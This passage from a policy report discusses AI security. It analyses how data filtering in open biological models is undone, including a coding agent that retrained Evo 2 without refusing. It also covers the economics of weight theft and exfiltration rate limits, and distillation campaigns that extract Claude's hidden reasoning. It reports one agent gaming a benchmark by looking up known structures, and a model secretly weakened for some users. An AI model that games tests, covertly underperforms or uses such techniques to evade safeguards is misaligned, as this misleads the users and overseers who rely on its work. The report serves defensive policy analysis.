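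Whether filtering could still work for much larger models depends on how that cost grows with model size. Between the two largest sizes tested, it rose about as fast as the number of parameters, but between 150 and 650 million parameters it rose considerably faster. If it keeps rising in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost up to $8,000. If it rises with the square of the size, the cost would be nearly $800,000, enough to stop most criminals but no state. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so we can't tell from their results which estimate is closer. They also measured the models' skill with viral proteins, not their ability to cause harm, for which there is no good test.

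### When a coding agent does the work

These prices apply to an attacker who knows how to retrain a model. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black), published by the research organisation GovAI in April 2026, argues that data filtering slows or deters adversaries without blocking them, and that coding agents are reducing that delay. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, to repeat the work of Black and colleagues on Evo 2. It took a weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused. Black and colleagues had withheld their dataset, but the agent assembled a similar one from public sources.

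The original work had taken an expert several weeks. The comparison makes the agent look somewhat better than it should, because other researchers had by then published useful training code. Lukosiute's engineering experience also helped, and the improvement on viruses outside the training set was too small to be statistically reliable. The experiment shows that an engineer no longer needs a biologist for this job, but not whether someone without engineering or biology skills could do it.

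Righetti and colleagues judge the risk from the altered Evo 2 to be low because other public models are better at the dangerous tasks. They are concerned about later, more capable models released with the same kind of data filtering.

### Managed access and rebuilt tools

Developers of biological tools can avoid the problem by withholding the weights. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter and Butchello (2026) propose sorting tools into four levels of risk and releasing only the lowest level openly. For the rest, developers would check who the users are, with stricter checks for getting the weights than for using a hosted version. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Anyone can use the hosted version, but only academic and other noncommercial users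 can download the weights.

Managed access restores the developer's ability to monitor use, ban users and make repairs. Its weakness is that someone who is refused access may be able to build a substitute, in which case the delay lasts only as long as that takes. Carter and Butchello note that a competent user with the code, the training data and enough computing power can make an equivalent model.

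*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), another October 2026 study, by AISI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tested whether an AI agent could do this without the code. The researchers gave four coding agents the training data for three published tools, along with either the full paper or only its abstract. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet. The table gives the score of the best agent's rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's, averaged over three attempts with the full paper.

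| Tool | What the agents had to reproduce | Best average score | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed closed-source tool | Designing chemically valid molecules | 101% | $13 |
| ProteinMPNN | Finding a protein sequence to fit a given shape | 110% | $19 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Generating new protein structures | No genuine success | $31 |

The agent was optimising for a single measure, so a score above 100 percent does not mean that it built a better tool. Chemical validity is also a weak test, because a valid molecule may be useless. On RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match the original, but its program looked up known structures and returned them. RFdiffusion3's own published training code also failed under the 12-hour limit, so a higher limit might have changed the result.

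Withholding the details of a method made little difference. On ProteinMPNN, agents that saw only the abstract averaged 85 percent of the original's score, compared with 92 percent for those that saw the whole paper. Agents may have relied partly on memory. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found signs in 17 of 24 ProteinMPNN attempts that the agent recalled details from its training, and a new tool would give agents less to recall. But the researchers found few such signs for the closed-source tool, and all four agents matched it.

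Refusals by one agent would not help much either. Claude Fable 5 declined the task, but the open-weight Kimi K3 reached 98 percent on ProteinMPNN in its best attempt. So managed access may delay a determined adversary for days if the tool is simple and its data are public; the delay is longer for a complex tool, though nobody has measured by how much.

However, the agents had one large advantage because the researchers gave them the data. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, an earlier version of DeepMind's tool, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost $50,000 on today's hardware. The protein structures it learned from took decades and about $12 billion to collect. Coding agents make training cheaper but cannot replace laboratory measurements that nobody has published.

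This is why Righetti and colleagues, like Maiwald and colleagues, want tighter control over dangerous data. The protein models learned little about one family of viruses from data on other families, and Evo 2 had the same difficulty with distant groups, so withholding data on a few dangerous viruses could work. But this could protect only new data, because the sequences used in all these attacks are already public.

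### A barrier that cannot improve after release

A company can strengthen the filters on a hosted model every month, but it can't improve the data filtering of an open-weight model after release. Later copies are no harder to alter than the first, while computing gets cheaper and agents get better at altering models.

To use invented numbers, suppose that a small group starting on release day needs 12 weeks to restore a model's missing knowledge, and that better agents halve the time every six months. A group that starts a year later needs three weeks, and one that starts after two years needs about five days. The developer can filter its next model more thoroughly, but copies of the old one remain available.

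Less skilled attackers may not have to restore the removed knowledge themselves. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. If someone posts a copy with its dangerous knowledge restored, the delay ends for everyone who can find it. Maiwald and colleagues therefore withheld their altered models, data and fine-tuning code. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may make biological capabilities more accessible in general. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that some companies are limiting how quickly the public gets agents that use biological tools. Those limits can delay attackers, but only until open-weight agents, which are a few months behind, are good enough.

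### The cost to researchers, and the case for filtering

Data filtering also makes models less useful to researchers with good reasons to study viruses. Black and colleagues warn that it may hold back vaccine design, where speed matters most during an epidemic. A laboratory can reverse the filtering as cheaply as an attacker can, and does not need to hide the work. Filtering therefore mainly burdens researchers who lack the staff or computing power to retrain a model, and coding agents will probably make retraining easier for them too.

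Managed access burdens people differently, because someone has to decide who counts as legitimate. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is building an AI system for pandemic preparedness behind such controls. It says a key challenge is ensuring that responsible users everywhere can get the data and tools they need. A rule requiring a university email address is easy to apply but shuts out a public health worker who doesn't have one. Hosted access reduces the problem, because a developer that can watch how people use a tool can risk admitting more people.

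Maiwald and colleagues describe newer training methods that confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model. The developer can remove that part before publishing the weights and could still give trusted users the complete version.

Filtering is still worthwhile for a developer that is going to publish its weights anyway. In *Deep Ignorance*, it added less than 1 percent to the cost of training, with no later costs and no measured loss on other subjects. Every downloaded copy has this protection, which stops people who would type a question into a model but would never retrain one. Filtering is a much weaker reason to publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to release. If restoring the missing knowledge costs $80, or even $8,000, the developer should decide whether to release the model on the assumption that determined adversaries will soon have the unfiltered version.

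## Protecting model weights from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, just as users of open-weight models can. Changes the company makes on its own servers do not affect the stolen copy.

Stolen access is much easier to undo than stolen weights. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in April 2026 to get a key to its models, including Mythos Preview. They had access to that model for about two weeks, but Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. If they had copied the weights, they could have kept using the model even after Anthropic found out.

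The thief also avoids most of the cost of making the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with the weights needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing incidents at Meta and Mistral.

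### Five levels of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. It defined five security levels, each by the strongest attackers that a company at that level should usually be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with some experience, several days, up to $1,000 |
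| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

These levels specify the attackers' skill and resources, as the ratings for safes do, but not how long a break-in would take. A company at level 3 should usually defeat a criminal group that spends $1 million, but the level does not indicate whether a state would need a week or a year. The report covers 38 distinct ways to attack, according to the testing firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote it. A defender has to deal with every one that its opponents can carry out.

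In 2024, RAND thought that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years of work and government help. It warned that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would require far more investment than companies seemed likely to make, starting that year.

Engineers now have a draft plan for level 5, but nobody has carried it out. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 security measures that are meant to be working by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan these years ahead. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes and that the Intelligence Security Lab is developing highly secure computing clusters. Even if the measures are working on time, several more generations of models will be exposed to theft by the most capable states before then.

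### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's main security standard is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). ASL-3 and RAND's level 3 have similar names but cover different attackers.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that ASL-3 aims to protect weights from most attackers, including criminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies. The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from flaws unknown to defenders. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. Someone with such access counts as sophisticated even without unusual skill. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, so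 ASL-3 is narrower in that respect.

Anthropic widened its insider exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 into effect. The exclusion had explicitly covered only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Anthropic calls the revision minor in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and gives two reasons for it. First, the biological danger it had in mind involves many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. Second, few employees could steal a model, so they hardly change the overall risk.

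That reasoning works if a thief keeps the model private. But a single employee who posted the weights online would give them to everyone, and Anthropic could not fix the leak the way it can fix a jailbreak. The chance of this may be small, but it depends on the most reckless person with access rather than on the number of such people.

The 2025 policy was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations alone, because less careful developers would then set the pace. The July 2026 version includes these security measures:

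| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly RAND level 4 |
| Automate AI research, or greatly speed it up | Complete ambitious "moonshot" security research, and log all critical development work | Roughly RAND level 4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

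For the two more dangerous kinds of model, Anthropic recommends that the industry defend against states but promises less for itself. By April, it had started moonshot research projects that might eventually produce very strong security, but promising to complete them does not guarantee that they will work. In August, Anthropic wrote that no leading developer, including itself, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of attacks.

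### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI seems to be in much the same position. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3 (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers*). The report also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies and thinks neither is fully at level 3.

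Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. An outside review can miss both defences and weaknesses, so the exact level is uncertain. The broader conclusion is better supported for Anthropic, which has said that it cannot stop the attackers at levels 4 and 5. For OpenAI, it depends more on the anonymous sources and on Rosen.

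Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's levels. It recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Its target for biological weapons was lower than the level Anthropic says it has already reached, but the two companies' recommendations for automated research were about the same. These were targets for the field, and Google's actual defences may be stronger. OpenAI's framework of the same year also required stronger security once a model reached its "High" capability rating, but it did not specify a RAND level.

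### How slowly a terabyte can leave

An outside attacker usually has to get through several defences to reach the weights. Anthropic's February report lists ten of its own. Employees' hardware keys won't work on a fake login page. Their laptops run only approved programs, which blocks malicious software. Even if the attacker steals valid login details, sensitive systems reject commands from outside approved locations. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its sensitive networks, so copying the weights takes longer and staff have more chance to notice.

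Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. If outbound transfers are limited to 10 megabytes a second, a thief needs about 28 hours to copy them out. At 100 kilobytes a second, the transfer takes about 116 days.

The thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and rounding to 4 bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with only a small loss of quality. The transfer then takes 7 hours at the higher limit or 29 days at the lower one.

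To see what the extra time is worth, suppose the company has a 5 percent chance each day of noticing and stopping the transfer.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for the full copy | Chance the thief finishes | Time for the compressed copy | Chance the thief finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 94% | 7 hours | 99% |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 0.3% | 29 days | 23% |

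The lower limit almost guarantees that the company catches a thief who takes the full copy, but a thief who compresses it succeeds nearly a quarter of the time. If the company could not detect the theft, the thief would always finish, and the lower limit would only delay a permanent loss. In 2024, Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights as bait, which would reveal an intruder before the real transfer began.

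A limit of 100 kilobytes a second is practical only on networks that need to send out little data. If a company's chatbots produce 10 trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, they send out 40 terabytes of ordinary traffic daily. A thief who hid 100 kilobytes a second in that traffic would increase it by about 0.02 percent. RAND therefore stresses interfaces that let people and programs use a model without being able to read out its weights. The limit also does not protect copies stored elsewhere. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own machines and laptops.

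### How long a stolen copy stays valuable

Stolen weights lose value as other models catch up. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about 4 to 7 months in hacking, so a criminal who stole a hacking model on its release day would have an advantage for about that long. If the transfer took 116 days, between one week and three months of that advantage would remain. A slow transfer therefore removes much of the value to this kind of thief, even if nobody notices the theft. A compressed copy would transfer faster, leaving three to six months. A thief could also start the transfer before the release date, since companies use new models internally before they sell them.

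Compression also makes the stolen model cheaper to run. Holding a terabyte of weights takes at least 13 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while the compressed copy needs four. At $5 an hour per processor, compression cuts the cost from $65 an hour to $20, which even a small gang could afford.

A state with its own AI laboratory would get more lasting benefits. It could use the stolen model to write code, run experiments and produce training data, with no company watching or limiting its use. If the model made the laboratory's research 20 percent faster for six months, the researchers would do 7.2 months of work in that time and keep the extra 1.2 months of progress after the stolen model was out of date.

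A model's weights may reveal its architecture, but they don't contain a full account of how the company trained it. Spies may find that knowledge easier to steal than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to attack research methods. These methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can give away some of them in a short conversation. A company that protects its weights but not its methods may therefore delay a rival laboratory much less than it delays a criminal, who wants only a working model.

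Other safeguards can also make stealing the weights more attractive. According to the blog post, Anthropic's August report says that stricter customer checks and defences against copying a model through its outputs make it harder to use a model without safeguards by other means. Improving those defences without improving weight security would push some determined adversaries towards theft, the one attack that the company cannot reverse.

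### The price of higher security

In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns*, Mehta (2026) reports Rosen's view that better protection would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow research. A researcher who now opens a model's weights to investigate a strange result might have to request approval or use a restricted tool.

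Some measures disrupt a company's work less than others. RAND points out that most people and programs that use weights don't need to read the whole file, so a company can restrict copying without stopping most of its research. Isolating the weights is harder, because customers expect a commercial model to be available online at all times.

The progress lost to stricter security rules can be weighed against the lead that theft would destroy. For example, a hypothetical company is six months ahead of a rival state's laboratory. Under its present security, the rival has a 30 percent chance each year of stealing its best model and wiping out the lead. Stronger security would reduce the chance to 10 percent, which preserves an average of 1.2 months of lead a year (20 percent of six months). If the new rules slow the company's research by 10 percent, it also loses 1.2 months of progress a year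 and gains nothing on this measure.

The sum leaves out several benefits of stronger security. The rival could not use the model to speed up its own research, and there would be one fewer unguarded copy that might spread. The public receives much of that benefit while the company pays for the measures, so companies will probably spend too little if governments leave the choice to them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to. If a rule covered every American developer, none would lose ground to another by complying, although foreign rivals could still gain. Rosen wants the government to help by sharing classified information about threats and lending its security experts.

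### Stopping criminals but not states

The best argument for level 3 is that it prevents the thefts most likely to spread a model widely. A criminal group might sell stolen weights or post them online. A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep it secret, and a state with a strong AI industry could soon build something similar anyway. Criminal groups also far outnumber the states capable of a level 5 operation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a similar distinction in *Superintelligence Strategy*, though they also want to stop rogue insiders.

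Level 3 security also helps keep companies' spending on filters from being wasted. A jailbreak search costing $14,000 is a barrier to a small gang only if the gang can't steal the model more cheaply. Most level 3 measures remain useful to a company that later moves to level 4.

The best argument against relying on level 3 is that it fails against the thieves who can do the most with the weights. For a state agency, stealing a model that cost $200 million to train is well worth spending $10 million, and the agency may also overtake the company that trained it. If an American company justifies rapid development by the need to stay ahead of China, a single unnoticed theft could defeat that purpose. A state's copy may also leak. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and a month later attackers used one of them in the WannaCry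 ransomware.

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's planned measures for models that automate research would be insufficient even if the company completed all of them. He thinks good security would address stolen weights and perhaps misuse by insiders, but not AI systems escaping human control or the concentration of power. This criticism doesn't justify leaving weights unprotected, but it is a reason not to treat weight security as a complete safety plan.

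Whether level 3 is enough depends on how a model could do harm. For fraud or known biological weapons, the danger grows with the number of people who have the model, and stopping criminals prevents most of the spread through theft. For a model that can automate AI research, one copy held by a capable state could be enough to do the damage, and level 3 does little to prevent that. Anthropic likewise recommends about level 4 in the second case. Level 3 is therefore worth having for today's commercial models, but it is a poor basis for deciding to build a model that a rival state would badly want to steal.

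No one yet knows how much time any of these defences would gain against a state. AISI publishes how many hours its experts need to break filters. A similar test of weight security would give a skilled team a budget and a starting point inside the company, such as one employee's laptop, and record how far the team got and when staff noticed. The company could keep the methods secret and publish only the times. The test would also address Anthropic's complaint that RAND judged its defences from outside.

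## Stopping rivals from training on a model's outputs

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, gives a rival laboratory some of what it would get by stealing the model's weights, without a break-in. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that distillation cannot copy a whole model but can let a developer speed up or skip some phases of its own work.

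### From answers to training data

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. The distiller collects prompts, such as coding tasks or conversations that people had with another model. It sends them to the teacher, saves the replies with any reasoning the teacher shows, and discards the poor ones. It then trains the student to predict the remaining replies piece by piece, the same way models learn from ordinary text. A distiller can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts or write practice problems for it.

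Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics often distil commercial models for research. The big American companies object when competitors distil their models, which their terms of service forbid.

A company that sells a model's answers cannot wholly prevent rivals from training on them, because the answers customers pay for are also the training examples. A single request for a careful data analysis looks the same whether the customer wants to use the analysis or train another model on it. The company can only look for patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of linked accounts. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert notes that a company could offer its best model only inside its own products, but he doubts that any leading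 laboratory would stop selling direct access.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes roughly four fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and under 1 percent to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added more companies and much larger counts. The figures below are all minimums and cover different periods.

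| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

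Anthropic says it identified the first three companies with high confidence from internet addresses, payment and timing patterns, request metadata, and what other firms had seen. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and some led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

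Other companies have described similar activity. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and used third-party routers to hide the source of the requests, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google reported one attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

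Anthropic had already accused Alibaba, in a letter to senators dated 10 June, of a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The counts remain one company's allegations about its competitors, as the think tank SCSP stresses in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026). The Chinese government responded in September by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

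### Defences, and the ways round them

The oldest defence is to find and ban the accounts rivals use. Chinese companies cannot buy Claude legally, so they go through resellers that open accounts with false identities and stolen cards. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, and it can demand proof of identity from users who seem to be reselling access or connecting from a banned country.

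Traffic detection works best when a distiller's requests look artificial. DeepSeek and Moonshot avoided this by secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 in ten days, showed Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the answers for training. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors, so bans or identity checks on its own accounts could not have stopped it.

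Another defence is to hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training another model than its conclusion is. Claude gives customers a summary of its reasoning, with a coded reference from which Anthropic's system can retrieve the full version. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning. One laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but it used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing the part of a conversation that comes before Claude's reasoning, which is a common way to extract it.

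Even summaries of a model's reasoning can help train another model. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. It scored 3 percent after training on only questions and final answers, and 52 to 55 percent after training on the reasoning summaries that commercial models reveal. On harder competition problems, its score rose only from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent.

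Allouah and colleagues also worked out how a company could alter its answers to make them less useful, and how a distiller should respond. Let *v* be the value of an answer as training data. The company's best defence multiplies the chance of giving that answer by e^(−*λv*), so the most instructive answers become rarer. The distiller's best response is to give each answer it receives a training weight of e^(*ηv*), which favours the instructive ones. Together, the two change the student's training mix by:

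e^(−*λv*) × e^(*ηv*) = e^((*η* − *λ*)*v*)

If the distiller favours good answers as strongly as the company suppresses them, *η* equals *λ* and the effects cancel, but the distiller still has to collect more answers. For example, if the defence cuts the share of responses that give a full explanation from a half to a fifth, the distiller needs 2.5 times as many requests to get the same number of explanations.

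In the researchers' experiments, student models that gave more weight to the useful answers scored about 50 percent higher against the best existing defences than those that treated all answers alike. The researchers' own defence needed less computation but still made answers take about 1.6 times as long to produce. A company that applied it to everyone would slow its service for all customers to modestly hinder the few who train rival models on its answers.

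Fable 5 takes a simpler approach. It passes suspected distillation requests to the older Opus 4.8, as it does with blocked hacking requests, and notifies the user. The distiller can still train on a good model's outputs, but not the best model's. This partly worked against Z.ai, which tried to distil Fable 5's hacking skills and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. But its staff then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. As with jailbreaks, how much safeguards can hold back a rival depends on the least protected capable model.

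That makes cooperation between companies valuable. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other labs and cloud providers. But Toner told the Senate that company lawyers advise limiting this sharing for fear of antitrust claims, and she asked the Justice Department to clarify what it allows.

### How fast a distiller can collect enough

Distillers need many answers, so interruptions hurt them more than they hurt someone who wants a single dangerous answer. But the number they need is not very large compared with what they have already collected. Lambert estimates in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a typical dataset for the relevant stage of training has around a million prompts with good answers. Z.ai averaged 200,000 exchanges a day in the period Anthropic measured, a rate that would produce a million in five days. At Alibaba's peak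 of nearly 3 million a day, collecting a million would take about eight hours.

A real dataset takes longer to collect, because distillers discard many answers and use some exchanges for grading or cleaning. Even so, the defences would have to stop about 94 percent of Z.ai's traffic to stretch its five days to three months. Blocking further requests also doesn't recover the answers a distiller has already saved. A company can still protect its next model, because a distiller has to start collecting again whenever a better teacher model appears.

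### How much Chinese progress depends on it

American security agencies make the strongest claim. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation "the critical core" of six Chinese companies' model development. The agencies say distillation makes development much faster and cheaper, but don't say how many months it saves. They infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are better evidence of how much the companies wanted the data than of how much it helped.

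Toner thought public information did not settle the question. She doubted that distillation was the only or even the main reason Chinese companies could follow so closely, and warned against assuming that their advances came solely from theft.

Technical estimates mostly support her. In February, Lambert called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He guessed that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens in a comparable stage of training. But more data from a strong teacher does not always help, and researchers have often seen a student model get worse. He did not think distillation was crucial, or that its benefit would be easy to express as a time gap.

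By August he thought its share was shrinking. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. A teacher model's answers can start this process but cannot replace the student's own attempts. Beren (2026) likewise accepts in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that a teacher's data makes it easier to start training a model to reason, but doubts that losing this data would greatly hamper Chinese laboratories.

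The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to matter. The dates support Lambert's view. Fable 5 was on sale for only three days in June before it was suspended, and it returned on 1 July, the month K3 came out. Moonshot could have used some of Fable 5's answers late in training, but it could hardly have built the model mainly on them.

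Test scores alone can't settle the matter either, because they don't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering, computing power or the pace of American releases. SCSP estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones on Epoch AI's general index by about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025. By November 2025 the gap had grown again to about 9, although the agencies describe distillation campaigns throughout that year.

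### Months gained

Nobody has published a figure for how many months the defences have gained. The closest evidence is a report about a single model. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had still hoped to release it by the end of the year, which would be a delay of one or two months at most, only partly due to the safeguards. The source expected new American limits on computing to push the release into 2027.

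Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. If so, users lost less from the delay to GLM-5.5 than its length would suggest.

To measure the delay properly, researchers would train two identical student models, one on the restricted model's outputs and one on the best substitute. The gap between them depends on the substitute. In the comparison where Allouah and colleagues found a jump from 3 percent to over 50, the weaker student had no worked reasoning at all. A Chinese laboratory cut off from Claude could use its own model's reasoning or an open model's, and Lambert reports that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. If Claude's outputs added 3 points to a student's score compared with the best substitute, and the laboratory otherwise improved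 by 1.5 points a month, cutting it off would delay it by two months.

Anthropic could supply much of this evidence. It says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but the September report gives no scores. Until someone publishes such a comparison, a delay of weeks or a few months seems more plausible than a lasting one. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories, which lack the data that companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance get from their own products.

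### Weakening answers in secret

A rival can also use a model for engineering work, as Alibaba did when it had Claude help build its training systems. Anthropic tried to limit this kind of help when it released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the attempt shows how a safeguard against rivals can harm other people.

In the document that accompanied the model, Anthropic said it would make Fable 5 less effective at work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Unlike the distillation filter, this safeguard would not notify users or pass them to another model. It would alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or make small changes to its weights. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1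 percent of organisations.

Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. It worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. It added that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical limit would restrict the people most willing to ignore those terms.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Lambert called the policy "appalling" and Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called it "shockingly hostile". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is itself misaligned. He said he could no longer trust the best model in the world for his work on open models. He also asked why Anthropic had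 not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology and hacking.

Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic agreed to do that. Users who ask for help with training frontier models now get Opus 4.8 and a notice. Lambert welcomed the quick change but thought it did not fully restore trust.

The estimate of 0.03 percent, or 300 requests per million, understates the harm of the original policy. An AI researcher who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened it. That doubt would have applied to every answer about AI research, including safety research. Users also could not have reported false positives, because they could not have seen them.

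Secrecy does have a defensive use, because an attacker who sees a block learns which wording failed. Three months later, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended that companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers only for particular accounts would affect fewer honest customers than altering them for a whole subject. But a wrongly suspected customer might unknowingly deploy faulty code. The agencies say that Chinese companies test answers for such countermeasures, which honest customers are less likely to do.

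### Public safety and commercial protection

Anthropic gives both commercial and public safety reasons for stopping distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Distillation lets rivals acquire the abilities of Anthropic's models at a fraction of the cost, and the resulting models do not inherit the originals' safeguards. Anthropic's research also suggests that a distilled model can gain dangerous skills in biology or hacking even if the answers it was trained on contain little about those subjects.

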